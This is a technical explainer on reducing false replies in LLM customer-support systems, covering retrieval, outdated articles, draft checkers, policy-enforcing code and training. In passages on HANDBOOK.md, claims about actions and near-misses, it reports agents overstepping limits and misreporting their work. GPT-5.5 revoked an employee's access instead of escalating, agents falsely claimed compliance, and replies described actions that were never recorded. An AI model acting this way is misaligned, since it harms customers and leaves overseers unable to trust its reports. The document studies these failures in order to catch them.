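Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, tested several of these choices in its contact centre. *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's tool, which suggests replies to staff based on 1,205 articles averaging 134 words. Google's PaLM 2 models, since replaced by newer ones, generated the replies.

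The older tool chose from replies that people had written. Human raters compared suggestions from both tools, using 1,000 real chat transcripts with more than 5,000 messages. In their ratings, the new tool's hallucination rate was 27% lower and its accuracy was 46% higher, and they preferred its replies 75% of the time. The first two percentages are relative, and the study doesn't include the underlying rates. A 27% fall could be from 20% to about 14.5%, or from 4% to about 2.9%. "Hallucination" here means any incorrect answer, so even a tool that only reuses human replies can hallucinate.

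Veturi and colleagues also looked for a similarity score below which the tool should ignore the search results. A message such as "Hello" needs no article, but a search will still return one. At a threshold of 0.7, the tool would discard 98.6% of the articles it found for trivial or off-topic messages, but also about 11% of those it found for genuine questions about the company.

That second figure is a serious problem, because a model without the right article may fall back on what shops usually do. If nothing passes the threshold, searching again or escalating is safer than letting the model answer from its training alone. Each company has to find its own threshold, because embedding models produce different ranges of scores.

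In another test, the researchers let the model decide when to search, using ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. With three retrieved passages, hallucinations fell by 13.5% and accuracy rose by 7%, again in relative terms. But the time within which 95% of replies arrived rose from 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. The researchers judged this too slow for live conversations, though it would hardly matter for email.

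Chain-of-verification prompting did much worse. In this method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. Accuracy fell by 44% and hallucinations rose by 27%. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, with accuracy down about 3%. These results may not apply to newer models, but they show that a company should test an extra checking step before assuming it helps.

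### How many passages to include

Giving the model too few passages can leave out a rule it needs. Home Depot's ReAct system had a hallucination rate 13.5% below the baseline when it received three passages, but 51% above it when it received one. With one passage, it also gave fewer "unsure" answers than the baseline, so the model seems to have answered more often without enough information.

The usual measure of search quality is recall at K, the share of questions for which the right article is among the first K results. In Home Depot's tests, the best embedding model beat the worst by 22% when K was 1, but by only 12% when K was 5, so giving the model more results partly makes up for a weaker search.

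Recall at K can be misleading when a reply depends on several rules. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each of the kettle shop's four rules, and the chances are independent, it will find all four only about 66% of the time. A company should therefore test how often its search finds everything a reply needs.

Giving the model too many passages causes other problems. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, note that longer prompts bring in more irrelevant text, which makes answers worse. Models may also overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval methods, lists this among the reasons models still hallucinate when given documents.

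The benefit of adding text also levels off. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked how often the supplied text contained enough information to answer a question. The share rose modestly when they raised the limit on that text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000. These limits don't transfer directly to support articles, but a company can run the same test on its own articles.

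### Related passages that don't answer the question

A passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. The holiday returns article, for example, didn't have the answer for the person who received the kettle as a present. Joren and colleagues call the supplied text "sufficient" if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

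In one study, models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved documents. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with documents that lacked enough information to answer. The second group may contain harder questions, so the documents may not account for the whole difference. Still, a related article that lacks the answer can apparently be worse than no article, because it gives the model material for a wrong answer.

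Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would also block some correct answers. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often because the answer was in their training data or the question had only two options. Joren and colleagues therefore combined one model's label of whether the text was sufficient with the answering model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Withholding the doubtful answers raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model. A company that always refused in such cases would probably lose fewer correct answers, because its private rules are much less likely to be in a general model's training data.

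A model can do the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 test examples, without seeing the correct answers. Such a check should catch the gift question, but it would probably pass the refusal of the kettle return. The ordinary returns article gives a clear limit and supports a plausible answer, so it meets the definition of sufficient even if that answer is false.

A cross-reference would help here. If the ordinary article contains "30 days, except for orders placed in the holiday period", the checker can detect that the answer depends on another rule, reject the ordinary article as insufficient on its own, and request the holiday one.

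### Several questions, several searches

A single search works poorly for an email with several questions, because its one embedding is a blend of them all. It is better to search for each question separately. For the kettle order, the system could search for:

- the return deadline for an order placed on 20 November
- refunds on sale items
- refunds of delivery charges

The customer asked only for "all the money back", so the system has to use the order record to turn that into separate searches. It also has to fill in what a follow-up leaves out. If a customer writes "And what about the lamp?", the system should search for something like "refund for a lamp bought on sale". Ganatra and colleagues used a small model to rewrite messages this way. At first, the model answered the questions instead of rewriting them, but adding one example to its instructions greatly improved the results.

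Airbnb's agent runs three to five searches per case and can search again if it finds that information is missing. In one comparison, its quotations were sufficient in 83.3% of cases, compared with 59.8% for a system that used the company's existing search service and could not search again. The two systems also organised and fetched articles differently, so repeated searching may explain only part of the gap. The agent took about 90 seconds per case, which is acceptable for email but not for chat. Airbnb's existing assistant took eight or nine seconds.

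Google's newer system makes the second search more systematic. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe these steps:

1. One model plans which sources to search.
2. Another splits the request into several queries.
3. The system searches and writes a rough draft.
4. A checker compares the request, the draft and the passages, and names anything missing.
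5. The system searches for the missing information and checks again before it writes the final answer.

In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the checker requests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The same kind of check could detect that the draft of the kettle email doesn't mention the delivery charge.

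The system answered 90.1% of 824 general-knowledge questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. Each question required several facts, as many support emails do, but the questions did not involve company rules with exceptions.

*SoK* warns that when a model searches repeatedly, a false statement from one step can become the basis for the next search. If the model misreads the order date as 20 October, it will search for October's rules and find articles that seem to confirm its answer. Later searches should start from the order record, not from the model's notes.

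### Past tickets and reorganised articles

A company's past support tickets often contain solutions that no article covers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (2024) describes a method LinkedIn developed to search them. Ordinary retrieval treats tickets as plain text, and cutting them at a fixed length can separate a problem from its solution. LinkedIn's method keeps the parts of each ticket together in a graph and links related tickets. For each new question, the system finds the relevant part of the graph and gives it to the model.

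The graph greatly improved the ranking of results, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.522 to 0.927. This measure gives each search 1 point if the right result comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages the points. In live use, the median time to resolve an issue was five hours with the tool and seven without it. Neither figure measures false statements. Past tickets can also be wrong or out of date. For example, a ticket from last winter that correctly allowed a return until 31 January would now mislead the model.

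*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) adapts the idea for online shops. Its system builds a graph of products and past issues, and searches the graph and a set of text documents at the same time. The graph could connect the lamp to its product line, and the documents could supply the rule on sale items.

Airbnb reorganised its articles by having GPT-4.1 read each one and build an index of about 2,700 summary pages. The pages describe which problem each procedure solves, link to the original articles, and bring together procedures that are spread across several articles. The agent searches the summaries but may quote only from the originals, so an error in a summary can lead it to the wrong article but can't be quoted.

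When related procedures were not merged, the agent produced sufficient quotations in 101 of the 132 cases instead of 110, and with no index at all it did so in 103. These differences could also be due to chance, but merging had the largest effect of anything the researchers tested. For the kettle shop, a single page on returns with both deadlines would remove the risk of finding one deadline without the other.

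*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* describes the company's current system, which lets the agent decide when to search and automatically improves the agent's instructions. In a two-week trial with live customers, the share of product questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. Customer satisfaction did not fall, but the trial didn't measure how many answers were false. It also tested several changes together, so the gain may not have come from retrieval.

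### Out-of-date and contradictory articles

A search for the holiday deadline may find last winter's article as well as this year's. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this problem, built from changes to Wikipedia. Models earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for saying they were unsure and −1 for a wrong answer. When they had both the current passage and an outdated one, their scores were at least 20% lower than with the current passage alone, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each document's last change, and told them to prefer the newest information.

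*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gave models one outdated document alongside questions they could answer correctly without help. In the basic set-up, the document turned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's into wrong ones. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

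Support prompts commonly instruct a model to follow the company's documents. This makes the model less likely to invent policies but more likely to repeat errors from an outdated article. A support model is also more vulnerable to a wrong article than the models in this test, because it usually has no correct answer of its own to compare with the article.

Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document but dated the question either before or after the rule changed. Changing the date alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also specified when the document stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

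An article should have an explicit end date, such as "This deadline applies only to orders placed from 15 November to 24 December 2026." A "last updated" date can't replace it, because correcting a typo in an obsolete article makes it look new. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking newer documents higher, but this reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, even when the dates were accurate.

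Removing expired articles from the search is safer still. LinkedIn's system regularly refreshes its content, retires old material, and limits each search to the latest version. It keeps the old versions so the company can later check what the model could have read. Once, when bad data got into the search index, the team redirected searches to content it knew to be safe, which cut recovery from hours to minutes.

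Two current articles can also contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that finds possible contradictions and passes them to people for review. The paper estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else there. The rate in a company's knowledge base could be higher or lower. Human review suits a knowledge base too, because only someone who knows the policy can decide which article is right.

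The best way to avoid contradictions is to state each rule in only one article. Other articles can link to the holiday deadline instead of repeating it, so the shop has only one date to change. Each article also needs a named owner who reviews it on a set date and whenever the policy changes. If no one owns an article, a customer may be the first to notice that it is wrong.

Generated summaries also need to be checked and kept up to date. Airbnb had a stronger model check all 3,168 links between its summaries and the original articles, and about 4% were broken, irrelevant or poorly supported. The team corrected those links, but the summaries will need correcting again as the articles change.

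### Facts about the account

When the software prepares a reply about an order, it should look up the order by its exact number in the system of record. Similarity search is the wrong tool for facts about a particular customer. Two order numbers that differ by one digit may have almost identical embeddings, and the nearest match could be another customer's order. A search index is also a copy, so it may still show a parcel as "in transit" after delivery.

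Even a good search can't make up for a missing fact about the account. In the one case that Airbnb's agent got wrong, the procedure had two phases. The information the agent received didn't make clear which phase applied, and the agent assumed the wrong one. A look-up might have settled the question, and if not, the agent should have asked.

A model can also receive the right amount and copy it incorrectly. To prevent this, the model can write a sentence with placeholders: "We will refund [card amount] to your card and give you [credit amount] in store credit." Code then inserts $40 and $45. The same method works for prices and deadlines. If the shop stores the 15 January deadline in one place, both its articles and its replies can use it.

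Placeholders guarantee only that the values match the record. The model can still choose the wrong placeholder, such as the order date instead of the delivery date, or write "to your card" after an amount issued as store credit.

### Learning from corrected cases

Better retrieval can't find a rule that nobody has written down, so someone has to write it down first. Airbnb's researchers inspected the 22 cases in which the agent's quotations were insufficient. In most, the agent had found relevant articles, but the articles lacked a step that experienced staff knew from practice, such as where to send a file when the upload page fails.

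Employees' corrections can reveal such gaps. In the memory experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the agents could already search all the bank's documents, so any gain came from the lessons they recorded. Each lesson had the form "when this happens, do that". Agents could record lessons only after a case was over, to keep mistaken ideas from unfinished conversations out of the memory.

The experiment also tested how much the agent could learn from being told only whether it had succeeded. These are the results for Mistral Large:

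| What the agent could use | Average success rate (pass^1) |
|---|---|
| The bank's documents only | 6.4% |
| Documents and lessons from pass-or-fail results | 10.3% |
| Documents and lessons from corrected cases | 17.0% |
| Documents and lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had recorded from corrected cases | 28.9% |

A correction is more useful than simply marking a draft as wrong, so it is worth employees recording the right answer when they reject one. The last row suggests that a company could keep its lessons when it changes models. In the other direction, lessons recorded by the weaker Mistral Large raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%.

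The agent did not always use its lessons correctly. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt at the same task only 65% of the time. The test also supplied perfect corrections, while real edits are harder to interpret. An employee may change a draft to improve its tone, or refund a delivery charge as a one-off courtesy. An agent could mistake that refund for a rule and promise it to everyone.

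For this reason, a policy owner should approve a lesson before other replies rely on it. If the lesson is a general rule, it belongs in the relevant article, where staff can see it and the owner can keep it up to date. A lesson kept only in the agent's memory can become outdated. "When a customer ordered in November, allow returns until 15 January" is correct this winter, but it will produce false replies next year if the shop changes the date.

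## Checking a draft before it is sent

A model with the right facts can still write a false reply, so a company needs to check drafts before sending them. The over-generous answer about the kettle order said, "Your order falls in our holiday return period, so we will refund the full $90 to your card," when the customer should get $40 on the card and $45 in store credit. The cheapest checks compare the draft's text with records. Others need extra model calls, and rules written as code cost the most to set up but almost nothing to run.

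### Exact checks against the records

Ordinary code can pick out every amount, date, name, order number and link in a draft and look for each one in the company's data. This catches a reply that gives an order's arrival date as 12 November when the recorded date is 22 November.

In *System X*, Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) used code to check the output of a small support model that either chooses an action or writes a short reply. The code flagged any web address, email address, phone number, dollar amount or order number that was missing from the customer and company data. In tests of two versions of the model, it flagged only five replies, all because the model had made up a web address by adding ".com" to the company's name. A later version of the model triggered a false alarm by writing "$3.50" when the data contained "3.5", so the code should convert amounts to one format before comparing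 them.

Bukhari and colleagues warn that unsupported policies and promises can pass these checks. For example, Cursor's "one device per subscription" contains no amount, date or link to look up.

The $90 draft also passes because $90 is the order total, which appears in the record. To catch the error, the code has to compare the card refund promised in the draft with the $40 card refund calculated by the shop's returns function.

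### Claims about actions

Another simple check is a rule like Nubank's, that a reply may claim an action only if the log shows a successful tool call. In the support scenarios in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), models sometimes broke this rule by describing an extension without calling the tool that records the offer. A customer could then rely on an extension that the company has no record of.

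The check has to use the log, because an agent's summary is poor evidence. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents follow long company handbooks. At the end of nearly every failed run, the agent confidently stated that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. In one task, GPT-5.5 should have put an employee's departure on hold and escalated the case. Instead it revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure, then described these steps as required.

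The $90 draft says "we will refund", so a rule about completed actions doesn't apply to it. The shop could require the agent to queue a refund before promising one, and allow the reply to state only the queued amount. But if the agent has mistakenly queued $90 to the card, the reply will match the log and this check will miss the error.

### Comparing each claim with its source

A more expensive check uses an LLM judge or an entailment model to automate the claim-by-claim review that people do by hand. An entailment model is usually a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

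Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built a checker for a version of Ganatra and colleagues' consumer-complaints chatbot. It works as follows:

1. The checker retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used and summarises the earlier conversation.
2. A language model lists the statements in the reply that this material contradicts or doesn't support.
3. A second call scores each statement's severity from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4.
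4. A last call compiles the remaining statements, with reasons.

In one reply about consumer courts, the checker rated unsupported phone numbers 5 for severity and kept them on the list, but dropped the closing offer of further help, which it rated 1.

The researchers compared HalluDetect with two existing detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and the chatbot. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were hallucinations, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

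| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |

The older detectors examine one turn at a time and often flag suggestions and polite questions, which no document could support. HalluDetect has far fewer false alarms, but nearly half its flags are still wrong. Its recall may also be overstated, because the reviewers worked from its output and could have overlooked errors it missed.

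HalluDetect missed a plausible but false Air India office address that did not appear in the reference documents. It also wrongly flagged an email address that the user had given earlier in the chat. A checker for customer emails therefore needs the whole thread and the account record as well as the reference documents.

The checker used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot. Anaokar and colleagues estimate about 23 minutes of processing per conversation, or roughly three minutes per turn. Their estimate is probably too high, because they assume that a model reads as slowly as it writes. Even three minutes would be acceptable for most emails.

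A claim-by-claim check should catch the $90 draft if the checker has all four rules and knows the lamp was on sale. If the order look-up omits the sale price, the writer and the checker will both treat the lamp as full-price. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which the deciding fact is in the company's systems but not in the model's prompt. More reasoning won't supply the missing fact, so the checker should make its own look-up.

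As with any comparison against the knowledge base, a faithful quotation of last winter's 31 January deadline will still pass.

### Agreement between repeated drafts

A system can also have the model write several drafts and hold the case if they disagree. This works best for invented details, like the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 made up, because they often change from one attempt to the next. The software should compare the decisions in the drafts, such as the amount and the deadline, rather than the wording, which will vary anyway.

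Suppose 30% of the model's drafts include a mistaken promise of $90 and the rest give the right answer. If the drafts are independent, three in a row will all include the mistake only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). They will disagree 63% of the time, so most of these emails will go to an employee. If 95% of the drafts include the mistake, all three will include it 86% of the time, so comparing drafts usually misses errors that the model makes consistently.

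AI agents fail some tasks every time and others only some of the time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts but solved only 8% of tasks all five times, so many of its failures were on tasks it sometimes solved. In the τ-Knowledge banking test, by contrast, most of GPT-5.2's failures were on tasks it never solved. An agent can't freely rerun a real case once it has changed a record, so the system has to compare drafts before issuing any refund.

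A model's confidence is easier to obtain, but it can be misleading. Bukhari and colleagues wrote 97 support cases by hand, and their first model made 21 errors on them. It assigned a probability below 50% to only one of those wrong answers, and 80% or more to 13. The model was at least 99% confident when it chose to cancel subscriptions that were already inactive. A simple check of the account status would have caught those errors.

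### Code that blocks forbidden actions

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolGuard, the policy-checking code that Kang and colleagues later tested. Before deployment, a language model links each rule to the tools it restricts and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The system turns those examples into tests, then generates code and revises it until the code passes or the system reaches a limit. After deployment, the code blocks any tool call that breaks a rule and returns the reason, so that the agent can revise its plan.

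The researchers tested the system ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Pass^1 rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. They also tried showing the agent the policy again before every action and asking it to reconsider. This produced 786 warnings, compared with 217 from the code, but pass^10 reached only 27.3%. The agent could ignore these warnings, whereas the code stopped the call.

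The generated code still needed human review. On 61 hand-written tests, the best version passed 82% on average when people matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model did. The code for one tool passed only 54%. The 22 tasks also can't show how often the code blocks permitted requests. In the later test by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard halved the success rate on tasks that required a permitted change.

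For the kettle order, code attached to the refund tool would find that the lamp was on sale and block the $90 refund. But the agent could send the email before calling that tool, and then the code would run too late. The shop can prevent this by making the email a restricted action too. The agent would have to submit the decision, the card refund, the store credit and the deadline as separate fields, and code would check them before sending the email.

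Those fields would also help with wrong refusals. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cases where the agent doesn't take an action the policy requires. An agent that writes "We cannot take it back" makes no refund call, so code attached only to the refund tool would never check that reply.

### Auditing each rule

Reddy and colleagues wrote four such checks by hand for the airline tasks. One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules don't allow. Without the checks, 78% of failures left the database wrong although no tool had reported an error.

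| Model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-4o-mini result is fairly reliable because it held up in new runs. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker, since the researchers did not repeat it and the plausible gain ranges from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

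Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's improvement came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. An overall success rate would hide this difference, so a company should record what each rule blocks and have people review a sample.

If one of these checks crashes, the system lets the call go ahead. This avoids unnecessary blocks, but for a refund, passing the case to an employee seems safer. The checks added little in retail, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes.

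### Checking rules with a logic solver

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, wrote a policy as formal logic and used a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. For the $90 refund, the statements would include:

- The lamp was a sale item.
- The shop refunds sale items only as store credit.
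- The proposed refund puts the lamp's price on the card.

These can't all be true, so the solver would reject the refund and identify the statements that conflict.

The test used GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The solver reduced the share of invalid calls to change data from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall success was about the same, but more consistent. From pass^1 (success on a single attempt) to pass^4 (success on all four), the rate fell by 26% with the solver and by 40% without it.

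One likely reason some invalid calls remained is that another language model reads the conversation and supplies the facts to the solver. If that model mistakenly records the lamp as a full-price item, the solver will reason correctly from that mistake and allow the card refund. A call can also comply with the policy and still not be what the customer needs.

### Translating a policy into code

Winston and colleagues first asked a language model to translate the airline policy into logic. The result contained errors and incomplete rules. After the model repaired its own errors, the code was valid but left out many of the rules. A specialised Amazon tool covered about 95% of the policy, according to an LLM judge, but some rules were too weak. One rule allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid it after that.

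The kettle shop's third rule could fail in the same way. If "Sale items earn store credit only" becomes "the shop may give store credit for sale items", the code will permit the $90 refund because the word "only" is missing. Winston and colleagues corrected such rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong, so their results may be somewhat better than a company would get on new cases.

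Automatic translation can work better than this. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Every rule was a prohibition, which may have helped, because a list of permissions doesn't make clear what is forbidden.

Some rules are hard to express in code. *PROBE* (2026) used 20 policies for a flight-booking agent, and fixed code could check 16 of them. The other four required a judgement about meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. The 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which a model drafted and people corrected, cover only the parts of three support policies that tools can enforce.

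Customer confirmation, for example, is difficult to check with code. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation history among the inputs to their code, but according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the generated code has no access to it. Another system that *PolicyGuard* describes looks for keywords in messages, so it can miss a confirmation in unexpected words, such as "go ahead" if the rule looks for "yes".

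*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that every step can pass its own check while the whole process breaks the policy. If the shop requires approval for any refund over $50, an agent could refund $40, $45 and $5 in separate calls and pay out $90 without approval. To prevent this, the code has to add up all the refunds on an order.

### Right answers reached by luck

A reply can also be correct even though the agent skipped a necessary check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked that morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the booking time. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the outcome is correct if the customer is right.

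To find these cases, the researchers replayed ToolGuard's code for each change the agent had made. Whenever the code needed a fact, they checked whether the agent had looked it up in an earlier tool call. The customer's statements did not count. If the agent had not looked up the fact but the outcome was correct, they recorded a near-miss.

One study tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, with GPT-5 highest at 17.3%. The agents most often failed to check a flight's status before changing a booking. The researchers had added a dedicated tool for that check to the benchmark, so the rate depends partly on their version of the test. Other look-ups that gave the same information also counted, though.

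The detection code itself needs testing. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote search code that matched one researcher's labels on all of about 400 runs, but well over half of the near-misses reported by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were false alarms.

In the kettle case, the customer might write, "I ordered on 20 November." If the agent uses this date without opening the order, its reply will still give the right deadline and pass every check of the text. But the next customer may misremember the date and receive a false reply. The shop can catch this problem by flagging any reply that relies on an account fact the agent never looked up.

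### Rewriting the draft

Some systems have a second model rewrite a draft instead of approving or holding it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, tested this on replies from agents working on research and business projects. The second model received the request, the draft and a full record of the agent's work. It had to answer the request first, report the result and define any name the reader hadn't seen.

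The main measure was whether the requester could understand and use the reply. A reply failed if it relied on unexplained information, was in the wrong language or didn't answer the request. Rewriting cut the failure rate from 52% to 36% when a model judged the replies in the reader's place. Human annotators, who didn't know which replies were rewrites, judged a smaller set and found that the failure rate fell from 52% to 32%.

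The evidence that rewriting makes replies more usable is good, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weaker. Factual errors, as counted by a checker model, fell from 0.73 to 0.54 per reply, and omissions fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Giving the same requirements to the original model cut errors to 0.53 without a second model. The projects also didn't involve customer support.

Anaokar and colleagues tested rewriting the consumer chatbot's replies. When prompted to stay within its sources, the chatbot made 0.77 errors per turn. An editing pass reduced this to 0.45, and a pass that checked each claim before rewriting reduced it to 0.59. But the share of conversations with at least one error fell only from 63% to 57% with the editing pass and to 50% with the claim-checking pass. The results are tentative because the conversations were simulated from 30 real chats and the errors were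 counted by HalluDetect.

A rewriting model can correct the $90 draft only if it has the order record and the refund rules. Otherwise, it may make the wording clearer but leave the false promise in place. The rewritten text is also a new draft, so it has to go through the exact checks again.

### How many drafts a checker holds back

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 replies were false, and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 135. If a company used that judge to check drafts and held every one it flagged, 95 of the 135 held drafts, or about 70%, would be sound. The company would send the other 865, of which 10 would be false, so checking would lower the error rate among sent replies from 5% to 1.2%.

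The result depends heavily on how common errors are. Here is the same checker on 1,000 drafts of each type, using the error rates from the earlier sampling example:

| Type of request | False drafts | Drafts held | Share of held drafts that are false | False drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 |
| Returns | 100 | 170 | 47% | 20 |

For questions about deliveries, the company holds back 99 correct drafts to catch 8 false ones. An exact check against the tracking record would probably be better. The more expensive checker is more useful for returns, but it still lets 20 false replies through.

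HalluDetect was tested on conversations with about four detected errors each, so its flags, too, would probably be wrong more often in a system that makes fewer mistakes.

Adding a second checker may seem an easy way to catch the remaining errors. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity, and the company sends a draft only if both checkers pass it. The benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. These are the results for the original 1,000 drafts, rounded to whole drafts:

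| Set-up | Drafts held | Sound drafts held | False drafts sent | Error rate among sent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 135 | 95 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Two checkers with independent mistakes | 229 | 181 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Two checkers with identical mistakes | 135 | 95 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Two checkers that miss the same errors but raise independent false alarms | 221 | 181 | 10 | 1.3% |

In the last case, the second checker makes the system worse, because employees review 86 more sound drafts and customers still receive the same 10 false replies.

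Different language models may well make the same mistakes. Bukhari and colleagues cite research by Rao and Callison-Burch, which found that LLM judges and models that choose between fixed options tend to be wrong in the same places. Bukhari and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether this also holds for customer support. But two checkers that receive the same outdated article, or the same order record without the lamp's sale price, are likely to approve the same false draft. It makes more sense to combine an LLM judge that reads the articles with code that calculates the refund from the order record.

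## Training and prompting a model not to guess

A checker can hold back a false draft, but it would be better if the model didn't write one. A company first has to decide how sure the model should be before answering, then train or instruct it to abstain when it is less sure than that.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule based on a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

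p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers. At 70%, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

A company can use money instead of points. Suppose a correct automatic reply saves the kettle shop $5 of an employee's time, while a false reply about a refund leaves it $45 worse off than handing the case over. The threshold t is then 45/(45 + 5), or 0.9. If a false reply about a delivery costs only $5, the threshold for those questions is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for public benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application, but a company has only its own application to consider and can at least estimate the harm.

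The paper also suggests stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, so that the model has a rule for when to guess. A model has what the paper calls behavioural calibration if it abstains whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold. The paper does not test this prompt or establish whether existing models behave this way.

### How ByteDance trained OlaMind

OlaMind, ByteDance's customer-service model, went through several stages of training before false statements carried any penalty. Gao and colleagues started from a commercial base model and took five steps:

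1. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reconstructed the thinking behind replies by top human agents, and the base model learned to imitate that thinking.
2. The resulting model produced reasoning for more cases, and general models wrote the replies. The researchers selected and refined the best examples, then fine-tuned on them, which means training a model to imitate examples.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model tried out different replies and shifted towards those that scored well. An LLM judge scored dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool use and a checklist specific to each case.
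4. The researchers fine-tuned again, this time on the best output from step 3.
5. A second round of reinforcement learning added penalties for hallucinations, business risks, forbidden terms and excessive length.

| After this step | Dialogue quality (out of 5) | Hallucination rate on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.28 | 23.7% |
| 1. Imitating experts' reasoning | 3.39 | 27.7% |
| 2. First fine-tuning on selected replies | 3.81 | 43.9% |
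| 3. Rewards for service quality only | 4.25 | 38.1% |
| 4. Second fine-tuning | 3.85 | 38.6% |
| 5. Rewards and penalties | 4.03 | 19.7% |

Training for service quality alone raised the hallucination rate from 23.7% to 38.1%. The rate had peaked earlier, after the first fine-tuning, so the training examples seem to have done more harm than the rewards. Perhaps good human replies contain details that the support agent knew but that aren't in the model's input, and a model trained to imitate those replies learns to supply such details anyway. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

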